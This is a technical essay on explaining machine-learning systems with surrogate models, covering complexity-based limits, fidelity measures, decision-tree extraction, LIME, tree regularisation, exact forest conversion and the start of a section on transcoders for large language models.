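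Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The gap theorem alone doesn't support this, since one error in 2^1000 is negligible by most standards.

### More inputs and smaller neighbourhoods

Rao also studies how a surrogate's size grows with the number of inputs. The results apply to functions with d numerical inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output changes by at most L times the distance moved. A table can approximate such a function. Splitting each input's range into m equal parts gives m^d cells, and the table records the output at the centre of each cell. Every point in a cell is within √d/(2m) of the centre, so the table's error is at most L√d/(2m).

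With L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, a function of two inputs needs eight parts per input and a table with 64 entries. A function of ten inputs needs 16 parts per input and a table with about 1.1 trillion entries.

This proves that a table of that size is enough, but a smaller description may also be enough. For example, a function of ten inputs that always returns 0.5 meets the same condition, and one number describes it. Rao offers a lower bound meant to hold for every function of this kind, but the constant function is a counterexample. The proof mistakenly assumes that the output changes as much as L allows. Even if the bound were true, it would require the number of bits to grow only about linearly with the number of inputs.

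A different counting argument shows that some of these functions do need enormous surrogates. Dividing each of ten inputs into four parts gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 cells, and a function can have either a small bump or a small dip in each cell. With L = 1 the bumps can be 0.125 high and the dips equally deep, so any two such functions differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cell. No surrogate can be within 0.1 of both, so each function needs its own. There are 2^1,048,576 such functions but fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs of under a million bits, so some of the functions need longer programs. A function with many inputs can therefore be this complicated, but it need not be. Rao expects smaller surrogates to suffice where real data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface within the space of possible inputs.

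Surrogates can also be smaller when they have to hold only near a single input. A global surrogate's worst error within a neighbourhood can't exceed its worst error overall, so for any budget the best local surrogate is at least as good there as the best global one. Rao makes the much stronger claim that, for a ball of radius r around the input and a tolerance of δ, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, without the exponential growth in the number of inputs. Rao thinks this explains why methods such as LIME are more tractable than global ones.

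The proof is sound when r is at most δ/L, because the output then can't change by more than δ anywhere in the ball, so a single number is accurate enough for the whole ball. Rao divides larger balls into small regions and describes a program that returns the right value for each region, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. The claim can't be true in general, because a large enough ball contains every possible input, and the functions with bumps and dips then need more than a million bits.

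A surrogate that consists of one number doesn't explain much, either. A supplier would learn from it only that the filter would give nearly the same score to any message almost identical to his. LIME's formulas are meant for neighbourhoods large enough that some features affect the score and others don't, and Rao's proof doesn't cover neighbourhoods of that size.

### Explanations that leave nothing out

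Suzuki and Wang bring in the system's performance as well as the length of the explanation. They argue that four things can't all be true together: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Their definitions cover systems such as chatbots, which may give different replies to the same prompt. A system assigns a probability Q(y | x) to each reply y given a prompt x, and they define the rest as follows:

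- **Complexity of the environment:** the average of C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the right reply y when given the prompt x.
- **Performance:** the average of −log Q(y | x), which is small when the system gives a high probability to the right replies.
- **Complete faithfulness:** a fixed program can compute the system's probabilities from the explanation, as precisely as anyone likes.
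- **Interpretability:** they require only that the explanation be short, since people can't read or remember a very long one whatever it contains.

Write ℓ for the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to prompt x. The theorem is that, for every prompt and reply,

−log Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the prompt or the reply. The same inequality holds for averages.

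The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the probability of every reply. A standard coding method then gives short codes to likely replies and long codes to unlikely ones, so the code for y takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program for y. If the shortest program for a reply takes 1,000 bits and the system gives that reply a probability of one in 2^200, the explanation needs roughly 800 bits, ignoring the constant and the logarithmic term.

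But 800 bits is about 100 characters, which anyone can read. When the theorem is applied to one reply at a time, the minimum explanation length it gives is never much longer than the reply. A program can always produce a reply by printing it, so C(y | x) is at most the length of y plus a constant. If a chatbot's replies are a page long, the minimum is at most about a page, which is short enough to be interpretable. Treating a large batch of prompts as one prompt could give a stronger bound, but how strong depends on complexities that nobody can compute.

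Suzuki and Wang also consider whether −log Q might be so close to C that the inequality implies nothing about the explanation's length, and answer that in general it isn't. They add that a system's own weights are a completely faithful explanation that nobody can use. A model with seven billion parameters at eight bits each takes up 56 billion bits. They estimate that a person reading English day and night would get through about four billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years. This rules out the weights as a usable explanation, but their inequality doesn't show that every faithful explanation is anywhere near as long.

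Suzuki and Wang also assume that the environment is complex in their sense. If the right output were always a copy of the input, a perfect system and a perfect one-line explanation would both be easy to write. They hypothesize that language is complex in this sense, and cite as evidence that programs could not write text well until very large models arrived.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop seeking complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that those who govern AI should assume explanations will always be incomplete. That may be good advice, but the theorem covers only explanations that are right about everything. It does not apply to a surrogate that is wrong about one reply in a million, as they acknowledge by listing partial faithfulness as future work.

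### When a short rule is hard to find or hard to use

Results about programs don't carry over directly to the surrogates people fit in practice, such as decision trees. For example, a system might read ten bits and answer "yes" if the number of ones is odd and "no" otherwise. A decision tree tests one bit at a time and gives an answer at the end of each path, called a leaf. If a path leaves a bit untested, the inputs that reach its leaf come in pairs that differ only in that bit. One input in each pair has an odd number of ones and the other has an even number, so the leaf's answer is right for exactly half of them. A tree in which no path tests all ten bits therefore agrees with the system on exactly 512 of the 1,024 inputs, the same number as a tree that always answers "yes".

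Adding longer paths improves accuracy only slowly. A leaf at the end of a path that tests all ten bits covers a single input. A tree with 100 such leaves gets those 100 inputs right and half of the other 924, for a total of 562, or 55 percent. An exact tree needs 1,024 leaves.

A linear formula does no better. Fitted to all 1,024 inputs by least squares, the usual method, it gives every bit a weight of zero. Someone reading the formula would conclude that none of the ten bits matters, although changing any one of them always changes the answer.

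Yet "is the number of ones odd?" describes the system completely in 26 characters, and a child can apply it. When every small tree fits badly, the behaviour may be complicated, or trees may be the wrong form for it. Suzuki and Wang similarly point out that earlier proofs of the limits of decision trees and rule lists don't necessarily cover explanations that define a step once and reuse it, such as counting the ones. Rao's estimate of a tree's complexity, on the order of the number of nodes times its logarithm, is likewise only an upper bound. For the exact tree it is roughly 20,000 bits, about 100 times the length of the question.

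A short description can also be useless for making predictions. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram uses the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by carrying out every step. One of his best-known examples is Rule 30, which fills in a grid of black and white cells row by row. A cell becomes black if exactly one of these statements is true:

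- The cell above and to its left is black.
- At least one of the cell directly above and the cell above and to its right is black.

The first row has one black cell, and the column below it soon looks random. Wolfram conjectures that there is no real shortcut to finding the colour of a cell far down that column. Without one, a person would have to work out about half a million cells to find the colour 1,000 rows down. At one cell a second, that would take nearly six days.

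Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as corresponding to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function, but Rule 30 shows that the two can differ greatly. Its shortest program is tiny, and a person can memorise the rule in a minute but still can't use it to answer questions about distant rows. Similarly, someone can learn how a tree-search program chooses moves without being able to work through the search. A person who knows Rule 30 may still be able to answer coarser questions, such as roughly how many cells in a long stretch of the column are black.

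Kolmogorov complexity does not capture this because it measures only the length of a program, not its running time. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this limitation of their theorem. They note that the networks behind chatbots and image generators use the same parameters many times, so running them takes even more computation than one would expect from the number of parameters.

### When several surrogates fit equally well

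Several short, quick surrogates may each make no errors on the questions asked and still give different accounts of the target. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis falsely found regions of its brain that responded to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports similar false findings in the study of neural networks. One experiment used probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, a trained language model. But a statistical test could not distinguish their success on any layer from that of probes on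 100 untrained copies of BERT with random weights.

The proposed remedy is to treat every explanation as a surrogate fitted to data, and to state three choices before judging it:

- **The queries.** These are the questions the surrogate has to answer, with a probability distribution μ that gives each its weight. A query may be about outputs ("what does the filter do with this message?") or about interventions ("what would it do if we forced this internal value to zero?").
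- **The admissible surrogates.** These might be all linear formulas, all decision trees of a certain size, or all parts of the network that could do the job alone.
- **The discrepancy D.** This is a measure of how far the surrogate's answer is from the true one.

The error of a surrogate e is then its expected discrepancy over the queries:

L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) ], with q drawn from μ.

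For the administrator's rules, the queries are the 100 messages, weighted equally, and D is 0 when the verdicts match and 1 when they differ. The error is 0.08. Changing μ can change which surrogate is best.

The residual risk is the smallest error that any admissible surrogate can reach. Suppose the admissible surrogates are all sheets with two rules, and the best of them disagrees with the filter on five messages. The residual risk is then 0.05. The administrator could remove three of her eight errors by choosing better rules, but she would need a longer sheet or another kind of surrogate to remove the rest. Rao's least error ε_f(k) is also a residual risk, where the admissible surrogates are all functions of at most k bits.

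A task is identifiable if exactly one admissible surrogate reaches the smallest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. The paper gives a tiny system that fails this condition. It has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, which both copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1. In the spam filter, A and B could be two separate link detectors, either of which is enough to block a message.

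The admissible surrogates are the parts of the system that might do the work: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. Each surrogate keeps its own parts and sets the others to 0, and it takes no notice when someone intervenes on a part it has left out. Their answers are as follows:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
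| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the queries are only about outputs for ordinary inputs, only the first two columns count, and three surrogates are perfect. The claim that only A affects the output fits exactly as well as the claim that only B does, though they can't both be true. More data of the same kind won't help, since there are only two inputs and the surrogates already predict both outputs correctly. Preferring the simplest surrogate doesn't help either, because it rules out the pair but leaves A alone and B alone, which are equally simple. If an engineer believed that only A mattered and switched it off to stop the filter from blocking links, the filter would go on blocking them.

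Once the interventions in the last two columns are added, only the surrogate with both parts answers all four queries correctly. In general, when some admissible surrogate answers every query exactly, adding queries can rule out other perfect surrogates but not create new ones, so removing queries can't make an ambiguous explanation unique. Where the available queries leave several candidates, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the first two columns alone, that means concluding that either part is enough.

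The example is easy because the interventions to try are obvious. Large networks often contain parts that can take over from one another, sometimes only for certain inputs, and finding the interventions that distinguish these parts is an open problem. The example also clarifies the complaint that a surrogate fitted to outputs may give the wrong reason for a decision. A fidelity score averages over columns like the first two, but the correct reason may depend on the others.

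The framework assumes a fixed distribution of inputs. It also excludes studies of human usability, because they concern what people understand rather than fidelity to the system. The paper advises researchers to consider human limits when choosing admissible surrogates, and cites studies which suggest that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. But the formula's score depends on the surrogate's answers, not on whether people can follow how it works.

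## Fitting a simple model to a complex one and measuring the agreement

The mail administrator wrote her two rules by hand. Researchers usually have a program search a class of simple models for the one that best matches the target. Palar, Saves and colleagues explain in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) that in engineering the resulting model is often a black box too, because its purpose is to save computing time. Interpretability researchers limit the search to models that a person can read, such as decision trees, rule lists and short formulas. The best readable model rarely matches the target everywhere, so they also have to measure how closely the two agree.

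### How to build a global surrogate

Suppose a bank approves or refuses loans with a system too complicated to follow, and an analyst wants a decision tree that imitates it. She doesn't need to see inside the system, but she must be able to run it. She works in four steps:

1. She chooses inputs, in this case 5,000 past applications.
2. She runs the system on each application and records whether it approves or refuses. She ignores whether the borrower later repaid, because the tree should copy the system's mistakes as well.
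3. She sets 1,000 applications aside and has a program fit a tree to the system's verdicts on the other 4,000.
4. She applies the finished tree to the 1,000 applications she set aside and counts how often it agrees with the system.

The test needs fresh applications because a tree with enough leaves can match the 4,000 by giving each of them its own leaf.

To fit the tree, the program starts with all 4,000 applications in one group, 200 of which the system refused. It tries every yes-or-no question it can form from the data, such as "has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?", and measures how well each one separates refusals from approvals. A common measure is the Gini impurity, which is the chance that two random picks from a group have different verdicts. It equals 1 − Σp², where each p is the share of one verdict in the group. For the whole group it is 1 − 0.05² − 0.95² = 0.095.

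Suppose 200 applicants have missed a payment, and the system refused 120 of them and 80 of the other 3,800. The impurity is 0.48 in the small group and 0.041 in the large one, and the size-weighted average is 0.063. The program picks the question with the lowest average, then repeats the search within each group until the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf predicts the most common verdict among its applicants.

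Fitting a rule list requires a different program, which searches for an ordered series of rules ("if the applicant has missed a payment, refuse; otherwise, if …"). The other steps are the same.

### What 97 percent can hide

Suppose the system refuses 50 of the 1,000 test applicants. The tree refuses 40, of whom the system refused 30 and approved 10. The two disagree about those 10 and about the 20 refusals the tree misses, so the tree's fidelity is 97 percent.

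The tree's fidelity is less impressive when compared with that of the rule "approve everyone", which is 95 percent even though the rule finds no refusals. The tree misses 40 percent of refusals. If the bank used it to explain decisions, two in five refused applicants would look themselves up and find that, according to the tree, they should have got the loan.

Other measures of fidelity bring this out:

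| | "Approve everyone" | The tree |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the system's | 95% | 97% |
| The system's refusals that the surrogate finds | 0% | 60% |
| The surrogate's refusals that match the system's | (makes none) | 75% |
| F1 score for refusals | 0 | 0.67 |
| R² | −0.05 | 0.37 |

The F1 score combines the second and third rows. It is twice the number of refusals found, divided by the sum of twice that number and the number of disagreements, which for the tree is 60/(60 + 30). *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses F1 for targets with two possible outputs, the share of matches for targets with more than two, and the average squared error for numerical targets. F1 depends on which verdict one counts. If it were calculated for approvals instead of refusals, it would be 0.97 for "approve everyone" and 0.98 for the tree, which would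 hide the problem again.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, measure fidelity with R², which compares the surrogate with a constant guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between surrogate and target) / (sum of squared gaps between the target and its own average).

R² is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the tree's 30 disagreements give squared errors that add up to 30. The squared differences between the system's outputs and their average of 0.05 add up to 47.5, so R² is 1 − 30/47.5, or about 0.37.

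The figure for missed refusals is also less certain than the overall score, because it is based on only 50 people. By the usual margin of error, the true share of refusals that the tree finds could be between about 46 and 74 percent, while its overall fidelity is within about one point of 97 percent. The analyst can easily narrow the range by running the system on more applications until she has several hundred refusals.

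These figures may not hold for next year's applicants. Suppose a recession leads the system to refuse 200 people in 1,000, and the tree still misses 40 percent of refusals and wrongly predicts refusal for about one in 95 of the others. The tree would get 88 people wrong, and its fidelity would drop to 91 percent although neither the tree nor the system had changed. Fidelity could drop further if the new applicants were unlike any in the old data, because the analyst would never have tested the tree on such people.

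### Getting enough data to the lower branches

As a decision tree grows, there is less data for choosing each new question. In one test, Bastani and colleagues used data from 404 patients to learn how a model predicted diabetes risk. A balanced tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so each leaf would receive about 25 patients, and the best question for so few patients may depend heavily on chance. But the model can label any input, including invented ones, so the tree can be trained on more than 404 examples.

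*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) among the classic methods for extracting trees from neural networks. TREPAN queried the trained network for its outputs. When too few training examples reached a branch, it generated more inputs for that branch and queried the network on those too.

The statisticians Leo Breiman and Nong Shang worked on a similar problem in the same year under the name "born-again trees". *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) describes the task as finding the tree that best represents the target's predictions for a given probability distribution over inputs. According to Bastani and colleagues, this method gets inputs for the lower branches by rejection sampling. It draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that belong elsewhere in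 the tree. If each question splits the inputs evenly, only one draw in 1,024 reaches a given branch ten questions down, so collecting 1,000 inputs there takes about a million draws.

Bastani and colleagues draw new inputs directly for each leaf they split. Their program first fits a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs, with one curve for each feature in each component. To split a leaf, it restricts the mixture to inputs that meet the conditions on the path to that leaf, such as "over 50 and not taking insulin". It draws a fixed number of inputs from this restricted mixture (1,000 in the diabetes test), runs the target on them and picks the best question. A leaf near the bottom of the tree therefore gets as much data as the first question did.

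On the diabetes model and on a controller that balances a pole on a cart, these trees had higher fidelity than born-again trees and ordinary ones at every size tested. They also outperformed ordinary trees in all 12 further comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Their F1 was 0.970, compared with 0.967 for ordinary trees, on a forest of trees that classified skin diseases, and 0.900 compared with 0.818 on one that predicted prostate cancer. In the main tests, Bastani and colleagues' trees also did better than rule lists and decision sets (unordered collections of rules), partly because those methods need numerical features divided into ranges first.

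The diabetes model had an F1 score of only 0.24 on its own task, so even a perfect copy of it would do poorly at finding high-risk people.

The invented inputs can describe people who could not exist, because the mixture treats features as independent within each component. The tree may use some of its questions to sort them. Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity on real inputs that they had set aside, so such questions don't raise the scores.

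They also proved that, as the number of sampled inputs grows, the extracted tree approaches the one their procedure would build with unlimited data. But even that tree can be a poor copy of the target, because the procedure chooses each question without considering later ones. For the system that checks whether an odd number of its ten bits are ones, no first question lowers the impurity, so a program that stops when no question lowers it will return a single leaf, however much data it has.

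### Matching the target near one input

LIME, the local method that Fleisher compares with idealised models in science, gives up on matching the target everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The terms mean the following:

- f is the target, and f(z) is the probability that it gives to the class in question for an input z.
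- G is the set of allowed surrogates, here linear formulas, and g is one of them. The formula does not use the target's own features. It uses a simplified description z′ of each input, a row of ones and zeros that records, for example, which words of the original text are still present.
- π_x(z) is a weight for closeness, equal to exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. An altered copy identical to x has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.
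- L is the infidelity near x. It is the sum of π_x(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² over all the altered copies, so an error on a copy at distance σ costs about 20 times as much as an equal error at distance 2σ.
- Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. For text it is zero if the formula uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so K is simply a limit on length.

Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses K words using a standard method that drops weak features, then fits their weights by weighted least squares.

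Ribeiro and colleagues used such a formula to find a flaw in a classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 percent of new messages, but the important words in the explanation of one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the training data, which could not have been detected from its accuracy alone.

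No linear formula will fit a target that bends sharply even close to x, so they recommend estimating each formula's fidelity on its altered copies and showing it to the user. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) adds that LIME does not measure the fidelity of the individual weights, which are what people read, or check that the formula gives the right class for x itself. An applicant could therefore receive an explanation of his refusal from a formula that approves him.

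An example in *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) shows how misleading the weights can be. A network gave a picture an 83 percent probability of showing an Eskimo dog. LIME divided the picture into 11 segments and gave the two most important ones weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the network's probability was 77 percent. LIME adds the weights of visible segments, so uncovering the second should have added 30 percentage points, but it added four. The two segments were next to each other and contained much the same information, and a sum of separate effects can't account for that overlap.

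The result also depended on how Sokol and Flach hid the rest of the picture. LIME paints each hidden segment in its average colour, which leaves faint outlines. When they painted the hidden segments black instead, Eskimo dog was no longer among the network's two most likely answers. A local fidelity score therefore measures agreement under one way of altering the input. Sokol and Flach replace the formula with a small tree that can, under certain conditions, match the target perfectly. With 11 segments this is at least conceivable, because there are only 2,048 combinations of hidden and visible segments.

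### Training the target to be easy to imitate

All these methods take the target as it is. Tree regularisation, the compromise that Barnett favoured, changes the target so that a small tree will fit it better. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its errors on the training data. Tree regularisation adds a penalty and minimises

(errors on the training data) + λΩ(θ),

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. To compute Ω, a program runs the network on the training inputs, fits a decision tree to its outputs and counts how many questions an input passes through on average before it reaches a leaf. If the network behaves in a way that takes 18 questions to reproduce, it pays a larger penalty than one that takes six.

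Training works by making tiny changes to the weights and following the slope of the total, but a fitted tree has no slope, because a tiny change in the weights may leave the tree unchanged or reorganise it completely. The original 2018 version therefore trains a second, small network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights, and follows the slope of that estimate.

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, found a single tree too restrictive because a strong penalty made the network too simple to be accurate. They instead had experts divide the inputs into regions that make sense to users, such as surgical and medical patients at different levels of risk, and fitted one tree to each region. Penalising the sum of the path lengths worked poorly because training reduced the easy regions to a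 constant answer and left the hard ones complicated. Penalising only the most complicated region worked, but it was about nine times slower than other methods because two regions would alternate as the most complicated. The final version penalises the few most complicated regions together.

On an artificial problem with 250 noisy training points, a network trained without a penalty was right on 83 percent of new points, and imitating it took an average of 17.9 questions. With the single-tree penalty, accuracy was 85 percent and the average fell to 6.3 questions. With the regional penalty, accuracy was 93 percent and the average was 8.2 questions. Both penalties improved accuracy here because the unpenalised network had fitted the noise.

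Wu and colleagues then measured how often the trees agreed with the networks on six real datasets:

| Dataset | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Bank | 0.892 |
| Gamma | 0.881 |
| Adult | 0.910 |
| Wine | 0.876 |
| Critical care | 0.900 |
| HIV | 0.897 |

So the trees were wrong about their networks about one time in ten, even though training had pushed the networks towards them. Wu and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they want the network to depart from the tree on difficult cases. A fidelity of 1.0 would mean that the network had learned nothing a tree couldn't express. A larger λ brings fidelity close to 1 and reduces accuracy. But a doctor who relies on the tree may need it most in the difficult cases. As with the loans, a score of 0.90 in critical care doesn't show whether the disagreements are spread evenly or fall mostly on one kind of patient.

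### Larger leaves and fewer questions

An ordinary decision tree predicts the same value for every input in a leaf, so it needs many leaves to follow a steady slope. Model-based trees put a linear formula in each leaf. Herbinger and colleagues compared four programs that build them, called SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. They generated artificial data from known formulas so they could check whether the trees had recovered the right structure. They used 1,000 training points, 500 test points and 100 repetitions.

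In one formula, x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, the effect of x₂ changes smoothly with x₃. A single linear formula can approximate it with an R² of about 0.85. SLIM trees fitted to an XGBoost model reached an R² of 0.963 on the test points with about two leaves and 0.991 with about 14. The larger trees add about 12 formulas for the reader to study and raise R² by less than 0.03. The four programs did about equally well at similar tree sizes, but the sizes of MOB's and CTree's trees varied less from run to run.

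In another formula, the slope of x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two yes-or-no conditions, so a tree with four leaves can describe it exactly. With the loosest stopping rule, SLIM and GUIDE used four leaves every time they imitated XGBoost. MOB and CTree mostly split on x₂, although the slope doesn't depend on its value, and produced trees with many more leaves and lower fidelity. Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB and CTree for smooth effects, where those two are more stable. If smooth effects need too many leaves, the researchers advise considering models other than trees.

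In *DeforestVis*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) limit each surrogate tree to a single question. Their program adds up the weighted votes of many trees, and users can watch fidelity rise as they allow more of them. They chose this design because ordinary surrogate trees grow quickly when they have to match a complex model closely. They cite trees hundreds of levels deep that were built as surrogates for image-recognition networks.

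### Different trees from the same target

Repeating the fitting procedure may produce a different tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them in pairs, counting how many corresponding nodes had the same question. With 2,000 sampled inputs per split, 52 percent of the nodes matched under their method, against 22 percent for born-again trees, an older method. With 20,000, the figures were 67 and 25 percent. Their method is much more stable, but even with the larger sample, a third of the questions changed between runs.

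This measure may be too strict, since it counts "income below 20,000" and "income below 20,100" as different questions. Herbinger and colleagues use the Rand index, which compares how two trees group the same inputs. It is the share of all pairs of inputs that both trees put in the same leaf or both trees separate. By this measure, two trees with different questions can be nearly the same surrogate.

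Wu and colleagues ran into this instability during training, because a penalty based on an unstable tree is itself unstable. The usual tree-fitting software considers a random selection of features at each split, so they fixed the random numbers to ensure that the same network always produced the same tree. They also pruned branches that didn't affect performance on separate data. These steps made training reliable, but fixing the random numbers only hides the instability from the reader. As they point out, many different trees can fit the same data equally well, and a doctor who sees only one can't know how the others differ.

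Local surrogates have this problem too. Herbinger and colleagues call instability a major drawback of LIME, because different definitions of the neighbourhood can produce different explanations of the same output. Analysts can at least gauge the instability by fitting the surrogate several times and reporting which questions or weights recur.

### Exact conversion and its price

A surrogate can match a random forest on every possible input. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on each output. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so the thresholds together divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's output is the same throughout each box. A single tree that gives the forest's output for every box therefore matches the forest exactly.

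*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents a program that finds the smallest such tree. Eight features with nine thresholds each already make 100 million boxes, too many for the program to list. Instead, it works out the best tree for small regions, stores the results and combines them into trees for larger regions, skipping splits that can't improve on the best found so far. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Even checking that a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard. In practice, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features.

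Vidal and colleagues tested the program on six datasets, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. Five of the conversions took less than 20 seconds. The sixth, for breast cancer, took 39 seconds to find the shallowest tree and 23 minutes to find the tree with the fewest leaves. A faster version, which guarantees an exact match but not the smallest tree, took 0.3 seconds on average and produced about 20 percent more leaves than necessary.

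The forests had 51 leaves on average, while the shallowest trees that copied them exactly averaged 567, with 2,279 for breast cancer. Even the exact trees with the fewest possible leaves averaged 227. A reader can still trace a single case through about nine questions, compared with up to 30 in the forest.

Much of that size comes from inputs that never occur. The forest produces a prediction even for pregnant men, and an exact copy has to reproduce it. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training example on one side, the average tree shrank from 567 leaves to 33, fewer than in the forest itself. The pruned trees still match the forests on all the training examples, but are no longer guaranteed to match them elsewhere. Their average accuracy on new data was 0.803, compared with 0.804 for the forests. The missing guarantee hardly matters to a doctor, but it does to an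 engineer worried about faulty sensors or deliberate attacks, which can produce exactly the inputs that the pruning ignored.

Researchers have recently sought a compromise between these two. In their survey, Vidal and Ferry distinguish empirical surrogates, which match the target on a finite set of examples, from faithful ones, which must match it throughout a stated region. They describe a method from 2025 that shrinks a forest by dropping trees and reweighting the rest. After each attempt, a solver searches for an input on which the old and new forests disagree. Any input it finds is added to the cases the new forest must match, and the process repeats until no such input exists. Two methods from 2026 compress the forest further by relaxing this requirement. One requires a match only on inputs that resemble the data, and the other only where the original forest was also confident. Unlike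 a LIME formula, these surrogates come with a guarantee of where they hold.

These guarantees apply to tree ensembles. Vidal and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an exact match is typically unattainable for neural networks, and the faithful surrogates in the 2026 survey are still for tree ensembles. Vidal and Ferry also describe hybrid models, in which a rule list handles the cases it covers and a black box handles the rest, so only the black box's cases need a surrogate.

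### The same output for a different reason

A surrogate that matches its target on every output may still work differently. In one example from Vidal and colleagues, a single tree reproduced a forest's outputs exactly, but its first question was not the first question in any of the forest's trees. Someone who assumed the forest's trees started with that question would be mistaken.

With an approximate surrogate, the difference can also lead to wrong predictions. Vidal and Ferry note that models with nearly equal accuracy often rely on different features, and the same is true of surrogates. Suppose that, among the bank's past applicants, everyone with an income below 20,000 had also been in their job for less than two years, and nobody else had. A tree that uses the income threshold and an otherwise identical tree that uses time in the job would then have the same fidelity on any sample of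 those applicants. But if a refused applicant got a pay rise that took their income above 20,000 before they had been in the job for two years, the first tree could predict approval while the second still predicted refusal. People can also produce surrogates that make a biased system look fair, so an auditor has reason not to rely on one supplied by the system's owner.

The analyst can test the tree's explanation directly. She takes a few hundred applications whose refusal by the system the tree attributes to low income, raises the income on each, changes nothing else and runs the system again. If the system still refuses most of them, the tree is wrong about the effect of a higher income, even if it matched every decision in the original test.

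## Surrogates for large language models

The bank's analyst could build a decision tree because every loan application has the same named features, such as income and missed payments, and gets one of two verdicts. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text of any length, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes a reply by adding one token and repeating the calculation, so a 200-token reply takes 200 predictions, each depending on the ones before.

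If a decision tree tests whether the seventh token is "not", one extra token at the start of the text is enough to move "not" to eighth place. Testing whether "not" occurs anywhere avoids this, but tests of that kind can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The properties that matter, such as whether a request is harmful, have to be worked out from the text, which is much of what an LLM does. More examples don't help much, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens.

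LIME can still show which words in one text affect the probability of one answer. To learn more than that, researchers have replaced parts of an LLM with more readable ones, studied one LLM in place of another, or simplified the internal activity of small networks. (It is easier to ask the LLM to explain itself, but then someone has to check the explanation.)

### Replacing part of the network

LLMs are usually transformers, networks made of stacked layers. At each token position, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Within a layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position with thousands of artificial neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so labelling the neurons doesn't explain much.

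At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with a more readable component, a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of units called features, and ideally each one responds to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and, if it is active, contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

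a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's estimate of the true MLP output y_ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weight matrices E and D to minimise the squared difference between ŷ and y across all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

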